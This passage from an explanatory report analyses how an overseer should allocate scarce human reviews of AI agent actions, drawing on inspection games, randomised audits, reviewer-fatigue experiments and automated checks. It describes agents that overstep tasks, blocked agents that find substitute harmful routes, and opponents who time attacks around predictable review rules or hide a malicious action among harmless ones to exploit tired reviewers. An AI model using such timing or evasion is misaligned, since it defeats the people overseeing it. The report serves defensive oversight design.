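In August and September, about 42,000 households a day submitted forms, and Greece tested 16.7% of arriving households. Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October, when there were fewer arrivals per test, the ratio fell to 1.36. During the peak season, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have. The team estimated what the other rules would have found by reweighting Eva's results, since no border ran them side by side. *Nature* published the work in September 2021, and Scimex's media release, *We could improve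 COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), gives the same ratios.

Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, which made estimation hard. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, report that using each country's raw share of positives was less accurate than assuming that nobody was infected. The typical error was about 1.8 percentage points when the typical rate was 0.2%. Eva instead pulled each estimate towards the average across all types:

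estimate = (*S* × average rate + number of positives) / (*S* + number of tests)

*S* sets how much weight the average gets, and the system fitted it to the data. If *S* were 100, a country with one positive in 30 tests would get an estimate of 0.9% instead of 3.3%. A country with thousands of tests would get an estimate almost equal to its own rate.

A more flexible machine-learning model gave unstable estimates on the same data. When the team added a single invented positive from one country to 67,154 real results, the model's estimate fell by 81% for a second country and rose by 504% for a third. A complex model of risk would probably be similarly unstable for an overseer with only a handful of confirmed harms.

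Because results were delayed, a standard bandit algorithm could also have wasted thousands of tests over two days by repeatedly testing an uncertain type until its results arrived. Eva therefore treated each pending test as if its expected result had already come in. This left the estimated rate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the algorithm moved on to other types. The same correction would suit reviews that take a day or more to settle.

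Some officials at first saw the exploratory tests as a waste. The designers persuaded them with a chart of the uncertainty around each type's rate, which showed that a type with a moderate estimated rate could have a high true rate. An overseer who reviews apparently harmless actions will probably need a similar chart to justify those reviews.

Eva found positives much faster than an overseer of agents finds harmful actions. At 5,400 tests a day and 2 positives per 1,000, it received about 11 positive results daily. The overseer in the running example would need about 57 working days to catch that many harmful actions, even with the best policy. Eva could discard results after about two weeks and still track changes, but two weeks of reviews would leave the overseer with about two catches.

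### Rare harms and unreliable verdicts

For the rarest classes, learning from confirmed harms is nearly impossible. Reviewing ten actions a day from the $10 class would catch one harmful action about every five years, and the agents and the monitor will have changed many times by then. The overseer can learn faster from more common events, such as actions that exceeded the user's instructions without doing damage. But these near misses are only a proxy for harm, and a policy that aims to find as many as possible may concentrate on trivial oversteps. It is therefore safer to use them to decide where to look than to measure what a review is worth.

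Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimates. Missed harms do limited damage to the ranking because the value of a review already includes the catch rate. If reviewers never recognise a certain kind of harm, the policy correctly learns that reviewing for it is useless, but this doesn't mean that those actions are safe.

False alarms are worse. Suppose reviewers wrongly judge 1% of harmless actions to be harmful, and the overseer treats every verdict as the truth.

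| Class | True value of a review | Value implied by the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $1,000 | about $2,240 |
| Second | $100 | about $1,350 |
| Third | $10 | about $1,260 |
| Bottom | $0 | about $1,250 |

The classes are still in the right order, but the differences between the lower three are now tiny compared with the noise. Distinguishing the second class from the bottom class would take about 130,000 reviews of each, which would use the entire review budget for about 17 years.

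A second reviewer can fix much of this with little extra work. Even with these false alarms, the best policy's 60 reviews produce less than one alarm a day, so the second reviewer can check every one. If the two reviewers' errors are independent and the overseer records a harm only when both agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%. About 8,200 reviews of each class are then enough, which takes a little over a year of the budget. The gate can still block an action on the first reviewer's judgment alone.

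The assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently is a strong one, since a command that misleads one reviewer may mislead the next. Ye and colleagues average several labels for each task because human labels vary between people and even between repeated judgements by the same person. Blocking an action removes the best evidence about it, because nobody sees what it would have done. If two reviewers disagree about a blocked script, the overseer can sometimes settle the disagreement by running the script on a copy of the system. Otherwise the record should mark the case as disputed and give a probability of harm instead of a yes or no, so that a single doubtful verdict doesn't redirect weeks of reviews.

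## Agents whose behaviour depends on the review rule

The guarantees so far all assume that the same actions would arrive whatever the overseer reviewed. This assumption can fail in two ways. When a reviewer blocks an action, the agent may try another route to the same goal without intending to avoid review. Or an opponent may pick actions because the review rule will let them through. The opponent could be the agent itself, or an outsider who steers the agent through instructions planted in a document it reads.

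### Blocked agents that try again

Suppose a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a database table, and the agent, still trying to free disk space, deletes old backups instead. If the monitor gives the new action a low score, the action runs unreviewed, and the first review has prevented less loss than the formula predicts. If the agent replaces 30% of blocked harmful actions with equally harmful ones that nobody reviews, the benchmark in the running example falls from $24,000 to $16,800 a day. The ranking of actions also changes if some are easier to replace than others, because reviewing an action with many substitutes is worth less than reviewing an equally dangerous one with none.

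The overseer can recover much of this loss by also reviewing the agent's next ten actions after each block. The best policy's 60 reviews stop a harmful action about once every five days. If reviewers also wrongly block 1% of harmless actions, there are about 0.8 blocks a day in total, which lead to about eight follow-up reviews. Those reviews would otherwise go to $100 actions, so they cost about $800 a day. If the substitute action is always among the ten, they recover 80% of the missing $7,200.

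An agent that is only trying to finish its task doesn't tailor its actions to the review threshold, so its responses to past blocks predict fairly well what it will do after the next one. But we can no longer use one day's log to work out what a different review policy would have achieved, because the agent would have acted differently under different reviews.

### One review for two actions

Modelling an opponent who studies the review rule requires game theory. In an inspection game, an inspector has a limited number of inspections, and an inspectee may break a rule when nobody is checking. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) introduced these games through the example of an inspector who can examine a fixed number of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

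The smallest case has two actions and one review. The opponent can make one of the actions harmful, and sees whether the overseer reviewed the first before choosing the second. If a harmful action goes unreviewed, the overseer loses 1 unit to the opponent. A review always catches a harmful action, and the opponent then loses 1 unit to the overseer. The opponent can exploit any predictable rule. If the overseer always reviews the first action, the opponent makes the second one harmful, and if the overseer always saves the review for the second, the opponent makes the first one harmful.

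Suppose instead that the overseer reviews the first action with probability *p* and otherwise saves the review for the second.

- If the opponent acts at once, the overseer gains 1 with probability *p* and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 2*p* − 1.
- If the opponent waits, the review is gone with probability *p*, and the overseer then loses 1. Otherwise the second action is certain to get a review, so the opponent does nothing. The average is −*p*.

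The two averages are equal when *p* is 1/3, and the overseer then loses 1/3 of a unit on average. Any other probability gives the opponent a better option. The overseer usually saves the review because an unused review protects the second action.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the game for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. If the opponent's penalty for being caught is *b* times its gain from success, the formula for two actions and one review gives *p* = 1/(2 + *b*), which is also the overseer's average loss. With no penalty beyond the failed attempt, both are one half.

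### Random review of many actions

With *n* identical actions, *k* reviews and no penalty, von Stengel's solution makes every set of *k* actions equally likely to get the reviews. The overseer can do this one action at a time. If *r* reviews are left for *m* actions, the overseer reviews the next action with probability *r*/*m*, the current budget ratio. The expected ratio after that action is

(*r*/*m*) × (*r* − 1)/(*m* − 1) + (1 − *r*/*m*) × *r*/(*m* − 1) = *r*/*m*

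The ratio is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. If an observer watches a martingale and must stop by the end of the day, its average value at the stopping moment equals its starting value, however the observer decides when to stop. The opponent decides when to act in the same way, and the ratio at that moment is the chance that someone reviews the harmful action. So if one harmful action must occur, no choice of timing brings the chance of review below *k*/*n*. In the running example, *k*/*n* is 3%, and the chance of catching the action is 2.4% after allowing for the catch rate.

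The overseer can't guarantee more than 3% either, because an opponent who acts at a random moment has exactly a *k*/*n* chance of being reviewed under any rule that uses all its reviews. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, give *k*/*n* as the value of the game and note that both sides can ignore what they learn during the game.

The result changes if the opponent can choose to do nothing. An opponent who acts only when no reviews are left is never caught, but never gets to act on the 3% of days when a review remains for the last action. The overseer can remove this option by giving every action an independent 3% chance of review, so that the opponent can't use past reviews to predict later ones. The number of reviews then varies from day to day, so the reviewer needs some spare time.

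A 2.4% chance of stopping any one harmful action adds up when an agent repeats the harm. An agent that takes one harmful action every day will more likely than not be caught within 29 days. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same calculation for an auditor who checks 8 of 20 controls a year and spots 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three audits.

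### Levelling the loss across classes

Real actions differ, and reviewing them all at the same rate would prevent only $960 of ordinary loss a day. A fixed threshold prevents far more, but in the running example it never selects actions from the bottom two classes, which make up 95% of the stream. An opponent who knows this can rely on those actions going unreviewed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which designs an audit schedule for AI agents, randomises the audits for this reason and treats predictable audits as equivalent to no audits.

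*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models how to randomise audits when targets differ. An auditor with one audit publicly commits to a probability of auditing each target and to a level of punishment, and the opponent then picks the target that is best for them. At the optimum, every target with some chance of being audited is as attractive to the opponent as the best one. Less attractive targets are never audited, since the auditor can use the audit better elsewhere. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several audits, including cases where some auditors can check only some targets.

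An opponent in these models knows the exact list of targets, but *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) points out that this doesn't fit a stream of alerts, because nobody can predict the false alarms. An overseer can assign probabilities to classes of action instead. For each class, let *L* be the largest loss that an opponent could cause with one action:

expected undetected loss = *L* × (1 − review probability × catch rate)

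To level this loss, the overseer picks a target *U* and ignores every class where *L* is no more than *U*. For each remaining class, the formula gives the review probability that brings the loss down to *U*. The overseer then lowers *U* until the reviews add up to the budget. With hypothetical values of *L* and a catch rate of 80%, the running example gives these probabilities.

| Class | Largest possible loss | Review probability | Average reviews a day | Expected undetected loss |
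|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | $480,000 | 100% | 20 | $96,000 |
| Second | $120,000 | 25% | 20 | $96,000 |
| Third | $100,000 | 5% | 20 | $96,000 |
| Bottom | $50,000 | 0% | 0 | $50,000 |

Under the policy that reviews the top class and half of the second, the opponent would choose the third class and cause $100,000 of loss. Levelling reduces this by only $4,000 per attack, and it also prevents less ordinary loss, $22,200 a day instead of $24,000. It therefore lowers total loss only if attacks come more often than about once every two days. Randomising can't make up for a small budget when the opponent has hundreds of similar actions to choose from.

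### Penalties, commitments and warnings

Random audits deter more when the opponent has something to lose. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study applicants who may lie to obtain a benefit. The expected profit from a false claim is the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. If the penalty is ten times the payment, auditing 10% of claims removes the expected profit from lying on a claim of any size. If the chance of being caught is 2.4%, the penalty has to be about 42 times the gain. An outside attacker who is caught may lose a stolen password or a foothold in the system, but seldom anything worth that much.

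Das and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, adjusting the audit probabilities to the day's reports does no better than keeping them fixed. One assumption is that each applicant is too small to shift the overall pattern alone, which would not hold if an attacker controlled a whole fleet of agents.

Some evidence suggests that language models respond to penalties too. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) had one AI agent report to a second agent, which audited 30% of the reports. A stricter punishment reduced the share of failed audits to 17%, and checking only a few claims per audit kept safety about as high as checking them all. That audit rate is ten times what the running example allows, so the result is only weak evidence about deterrence at 3%.

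Harsher penalties can also fail to reduce violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to an AI system and its auditor. If the auditor decides each time whether an audit is worth the effort, violations settle at the rate where auditing is just worthwhile. That rate depends on the auditor's costs and rewards, so a harsher penalty leads only to fewer audits.

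The overseer can avoid this by committing to a review probability in advance, as Maschler proposed in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966). In the game with two actions and one review, suppose the overseer loses half a unit when it catches an attempt, instead of gaining one. Without a commitment, the opponent acts at once with probability 2/3, and the overseer loses 2/3 of a unit on average. If the overseer publicly commits to reviewing the first action with probability 1/3, the opponent gains nothing by acting while the review remains, so it waits, and the overseer's average loss falls to 1/3 of a unit.

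An overseer can therefore publish the review probabilities, as long as the individual draws stay secret. Sticking to those probabilities may be harder, because after months of reviews that find nothing, managers will want to use the reviews for something else. Von Stengel's inspector leaves each decision to a "roulette wheel", and an overseer could likewise have software make the draws so that a busy reviewer can't skip them.

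Warnings can make a small audit budget more effective. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a hospital where staff may open patients' records without a good reason. Suspicious requests trigger alerts one at a time. For each alert, the system immediately decides whether to warn the user that someone may investigate, and sets the probability of an audit at the end of the day. It then updates the remaining budget and plans for the expected number of later alerts. These features make this one of the closest existing models to an overseer facing strategic agents.

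Suppose a snooping employee gains 1 unit if nobody audits the access and loses 4 if someone does. If 10% of alerts are audited, the expected gain from snooping is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the employee goes ahead. Suppose instead that the system warns the employee about every access it will audit and about four in nine of the others. Half of all alerts carry a warning, and one warning in five leads to an audit. After a warning, the expected gain from snooping is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the employee may as well stop. The same number of audits now prevents half of the violations, but the other half go ahead unaudited.

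Yan and colleagues tested their method on 10 million record accesses with more than 26,000 alerts, and it gave the auditor consistently better results than game-theoretic methods that don't use warnings. They also account for the harm done when a warning deters staff who have a legitimate reason to open a record. The method depends on people fearing that they will be caught, and its audits come after the access, too late to prevent an irreversible action.

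### When the agent chooses what a person sees

Some systems let the agent decide what to bring to a person. For example, it might search through possible repairs for a fault and propose one for approval. In *Delegated Online Search*, Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2022) model an agent that sees options one at a time and must propose or discard each before seeing the next. The person announces in advance which options they will accept, and the search ends with the first proposal.

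| Round | Option | Probability | Worth to the agent | Worth to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 25% | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | C | 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | D | 25% | 16 | 4 |

A person searching alone would take B if it appeared and otherwise wait for round 2, and would get 5 on average. If the agent searches and D is acceptable, the agent always waits, because a 25% chance of 16 is worth more than a guaranteed 3. The person then gets at most 4. The best rule accepts only B and C and yields 4.25. It rejects D, which is worth as much to the person as C, only to stop the agent from waiting.

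With *n* options, the person may get only on the order of 1/*n* of what they could get by searching alone. In the worst case, each option has a 1/*n* chance of being useful to the person, and the agent's own gain varies enormously and independently. The agent keeps passing over useful options in the hope of finding a better one for itself. The person can prevent this only by refusing most later options, including useful ones. Allowing *k* proposals raises the fraction only to the order of *k*/*n*, about what the person could guarantee by looking at *k* options at random.

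That case is extreme. With 100 options, the agent's best option must be worth about 10^792 times as much to it as its worst. Braun and colleagues show how milder conflicts of interest restore a better share:

- If the agent's best option is worth at most α times its worst, the share is of order log log α/log α, and no rule can improve on that order. If the person can't see what a proposal is worth to the agent, the share falls to about 1/√α when the person knows the distributions, and to order 1/α when the agent's values are entirely unknown.
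- If the two sides never disagree about the relative worth of two options by more than a factor of β, the share is of order 1/log β. The person groups options by the ratio of their own gain to the agent's, then accepts only the most promising group. Within a group, what is best for the agent is nearly best for the person.

When the disagreement is small, the person doesn't need to know the agent's interests. Accepting every proposal guarantees 1/β, or a quarter when β is 4. For an overseer, the results favour having a separate monitor choose which actions a human reviews. An agent's own requests for review can supplement the monitor's choices, but if its interests differ widely from the overseer's, those requests may guarantee little more than random selection would.

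### Whether random audits are worth their cost

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to threshold-triggered ones, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Suppose the overseer in the running example moves ten of the 60 reviews to random actions in the bottom two classes. This gives up about $1,000 of ordinary value a day, and the random audits recover only about $20 of it.

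In return, the audits cover 0.5% of the 1,900 low-score actions and stop about 0.4% of the attacks among them. If an attack costs $125,000, the audits prevent an average of about $530 in harm per attack. Even with an attack every day, they would cost more than the harm they prevent.

Even if current agents rarely behave strategically, as critics could argue, the review rule also has to work against outsiders who plant instructions for them. A good threshold is better than a random draw against mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files after misreading an instruction. But an agent under an outsider's control can exploit gaps in the rule without any strategy of its own. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which studies database audits, assumes that violators will adjust to the audit policy, weighing what they gain against the chance and consequences of detection. An overseer who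 expects this of employees has no reason to expect less of outsiders.

The better response to the cost is to limit the random audits to actions that could do serious harm. Suppose only 100 of the 1,900 low-score actions use a permission of that kind, such as sending money. Ten random audits would cover 10% of these actions and stop 8% of attacks. If an attack costs $125,000, the audits save more than they cost when attacks come more often than about once in ten days. At $1 million an attack, the threshold is about once in 80 days. The overseer should group actions by what they can do, because an opponent may be able to influence the monitor's score but can't send money without using the payment tool. Taking that permission away from half of the 100 actions would double the share audited with the same ten audits.

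## Reviewers who tire as requests mount up

In the running example, a reviewer stops 80% of the harmful actions they see, whether it is their first review of the day or their sixtieth. Experiments from 2026 found lower catch rates, and the largest found that people catch less after answering many requests. If reviewers tire, the budget problem changes, because each review uses some of the attention that later reviews need.

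### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

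The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that can replace these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This drop may not be due to fatigue alone. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the least careful from the start. Another limit is that Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify changing its default setting. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer with a live database would. A dedicated reviewer who spends eight minutes on each action would probably catch more than someone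 interrupted while coding.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer of all 2,000 actions in the running example would approve more than 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they read closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue as much as trust.

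Some people respond to the load by turning review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Some did this to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. But experienced users don't necessarily stop paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

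Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

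This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, there would be 6.3 flagged sessions with serious harm per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate instead. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

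### Other influences on the catch rate

The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer sees. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send a file that has an ordinary name but that it built from the raw invoices.

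With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the display quoted the user's original instruction and linked the request to the earlier steps that made it harmful, they approved 24%. Approval of safe requests also fell, from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts, since a plain chronological log of them brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. The further drop to 24% from organising the facts could be due to chance.

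Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds with the fuller display and 16 with the conventional prompt. In the time one fuller display takes, a reviewer could answer two conventional prompts, with a 45% chance of catching harm in each instead of a 76% chance in one. Two quick reviews prevent more loss only if the second action is worth at least about two-thirds as much as the first. In the running example, the second class is worth a tenth of the top class, so reviewers should take the extra time on $1,000 actions.

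Two other studies tested people who saw many harmful requests. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that overstepped the agent's task, such as reading stored credentials. The command players missed most often ran a script with a familiar name, and 65% of players approved it even though the script's harmful contents appeared in the log just above the prompt. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a game, perhaps because time was running out.

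*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

| Study | Harmful or excessive requests | Share that people caught |
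|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | half | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller display | half | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Wauters | about a third | about two-thirds |

The table fits the idea that people catch a much larger share of bad requests when such requests are common, though it isn't a controlled comparison because the people, tasks and harms differ. Bad requests are rare for an overseer, since even top-class actions in the running example are harmful only 1% of the time. If reviewers there caught 13.6% of harmful actions instead of 80%, the hindsight benchmark would fall from $24,000 a day to $4,080. The ranking of actions would stay the same, so the same thresholds would apply but prevent far less loss. An overseer can measure reviewers' actual catch rate with seeded test actions.

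### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan simulated how fatigue affects a guard that sends risky actions to a human, using the 125 labelled actions described earlier. In the simulation, the reviewer's reliability on review number ℓ of the day is

reliability = max{0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)}

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention slips. Each review beyond *C* lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A dangerous action gets through if the guard doesn't send it to the reviewer or if the tired reviewer approves it.

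| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review is worse than the best policy at every capacity, because routine requests tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. The best policy still sends most actions. At a capacity of 10, it sends about 80, even though the reviewer reaches the 20% floor after 50 reviews. In this model, fatigue justifies dropping the least risky third of requests, but not cutting reviews to a handful.

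An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Turan compared two guards, each with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When a cautious guard sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When a guard sends 26% of them, the attack never succeeds before about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it succeeds 80% of the time.

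These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to real people. In Anthropic's later experiment, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, a relative drop of about 70%. Turan's formula gives a similar relative drop with a capacity of 25: 52% by the 51st review and 80% from the 65th. But Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers initially caught about one dangerous command in six. Anthropic's two data points also can't show whether attention fades gradually or drops suddenly.

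Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. The three simulated reviewers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If people differ as much as these simulated reviewers, some apparent misses are differences of opinion, and an organisation that divides reviews among several people needs shared rules about what to block.

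### Fatigue in the review budget

Suppose the reviewer in the running example follows Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, so the catch rate is 80% times reliability. One person doing 60 reviews keeps 79% of full reliability on average, but only 30% on the last review. If the valuable actions arrive evenly through the day, the $24,000 benchmark falls to about $19,000. Two people doing 30 reviews each keep 99%, so they can prevent almost $23,800 in losses. This takes no more reviewing time, as long as each can spend the rest of the day on less tiring work.

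With only one reviewer, the overseer should send fewer actions. Suppose the reviewer has just finished 25 reviews and expects ten more $1,000 actions before going home. Reviewing a $100 action now would prevent $98 of loss, but it would also lower the share of loss prevented by each of the ten later reviews by two percentage points, for a total loss of 10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = $200. The overseer should therefore let the $100 action through, even if there are reviews to spare. If only four $1,000 actions were still to come, the loss would be $80 and the review would be worthwhile.

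The threshold therefore becomes

threshold = (value of saving the review for later + loss on later reviews) ÷ present reliability

Both the added loss and the division by reliability raise it. On a day with 20 actions worth $1,000 each and 80 worth $100 each, all spread evenly, a reviewer who spaces reviews evenly does best with about 33. Those reviews prevent about $20,800 of loss, compared with $19,000 if the reviewer does all 60.

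Fatigue affects only later reviews, so the last review of the day does not reduce the quality of any other. If the gate could hold the actions until the reviewer had checked the 20 most valuable ones, the 60 reviews would together prevent about $22,700 in losses, but holding the actions would delay the agents.

The backward recursion can still find the optimal threshold. With one reviewer, the number of reviews left also determines how many the reviewer has done, so the table of thresholds doesn't need to grow. The table would need another variable if breaks restored some attention. The bounded-regret guarantee for the Budget-Ratio policy no longer applies, because it assumes that earlier decisions don't change what a review is worth.

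A computer can also learn such a policy. In learning to defer, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds fatigue to this problem with a method called FALCON, which models a person's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then falling along an S-shaped curve. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%.

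FALCON's policy depends on both the current case and how many cases the person has already handled. It has an upper and a lower limit on the person's workload. During training, a penalty on using the person grows whenever the workload exceeds the upper limit, much as pacing raises the penalty on requesting a review. A second penalty discourages using the person too little.

On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, however the work was divided between person and machine. It also worked with fatigue curves that weren't used in its training, which matters because an overseer rarely knows a reviewer's curve. But the tests used a simulated person who made errors at random according to the assumed curve, so they don't show whether real reviewers tire in this way.

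*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate workload limit for each person. Its method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each person is to misjudge each case, then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors within those limits. In fraud detection tests with nine simulated analysts, it reduced that cost by an average of 8.4%.

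DeCCaF doesn't model analyst fatigue, so its workload limits prevent fatigue only if a manager sets them low enough. Under Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, a limit of 30 reviews a day keeps a person's reliability at 90% or higher. Within that limit, DeCCaF could send each action to the reviewer who best understands the tool involved, if the gate can hold actions long enough to form a batch.

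### Questions that agents ask

Agents also use people's attention by asking questions about the task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tests caps on these questions, called interruption budgets, with eight language models in four areas of customer service. Each question uses one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is unnecessary.

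| Maximum questions per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share kept of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Agents with capped questions kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. This makes the caps look more effective than they were, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the reward. A firm cap still worked much better than telling agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. Another language model simulated the users, and the results depended partly on how readily those users volunteered information.

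When the budget for these questions runs out, the agent continues without answers and may do the task less well, whereas an agent that continues without a safety review may do serious harm. The study's caps don't cover confirmations that the service's rules require, so its results don't show how many safety reviews an overseer can safely drop. The average reward could also be 90% even if one action in 10,000 were disastrous. The agent decides when to ask these questions, but an overseer shouldn't let it choose which actions get a safety review.

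The two kinds of request still compete if the same person handles both. Suppose a reviewer answers 20 agent questions before doing 30 safety reviews, and each question is as tiring as a review. Under Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, average reliability on the safety reviews falls from 99% to 78%. The overseer should therefore count questions toward the reviewer's workload.

Needless questions may be especially tiring. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their judgments little better than chance.

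### An automated check first

An overseer can also reduce the load by having an automated check screen every action first and send people only the ones it can't resolve. The case for this is strong if the check performs as well as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment. Harmful actions in the running example cost an average of $40,000 a day without oversight. A check that blocked 89% of them would prevent $35,600 of that loss, while the best 60 human reviews would prevent $24,000 even if the reviewer never tired. At the false-alarm rate given earlier, one person could also examine every harmless action that the check blocked.

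Having people review the commands that the check lets through may add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both the check and the tester to approve a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers didn't know any of the commands were dangerous, and a dedicated reviewer might do better.

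Allowing people to overrule the check can let more harmful actions through. In one version of Yan's study, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The ten included all seven that went beyond the task, but participants approved 46% of those seven. Participants who reviewed all 18 actions approved 40% of the same seven, so the shorter list didn't make people stricter. If reviewers in the running example released 46% of the harmful actions that the check had blocked, the overall catch rate would fall from 89% to 48%.

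Some of those approvals were reasonable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might welcome. But 43% of participants also let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require. For actions that could do serious damage, it is safer to let either the check or the person block them.

Claude Code uses less human attention than either arrangement. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The overseer should watch the agent's next few actions after any block, whether it came from auto mode or a human reviewer.

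People are most useful when they have information that the check lacks. Anthropic examined harmful actions that an earlier version of auto mode had let through. In most cases, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The person who made the request can say in seconds whether they agreed to an action, while a central reviewer would have to guess. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

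Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills and awareness they need to correct it. A reviewer who sees only a few difficult cases a day may be less tired but also less able to judge them. Their remedies include rotating reviewers, training people to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses that make reviewers think before approving.

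They also cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The gate could therefore hide the check's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. It could also show the reviewer evidence that the check doesn't receive. For example, auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, such as the contents of a file. A reviewer who can see those results has a better chance of catching what the classifier missed.

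## Checking a review policy before and after it is used

The monitor scores every action, reviewed or not, so an overseer can test a policy on actions from past days before relying on it. These tests measure how well a policy uses the scores. The overseer needs random audits and seeded test actions to find out whether the scores are right and whether reviewers stop the harmful actions they see.

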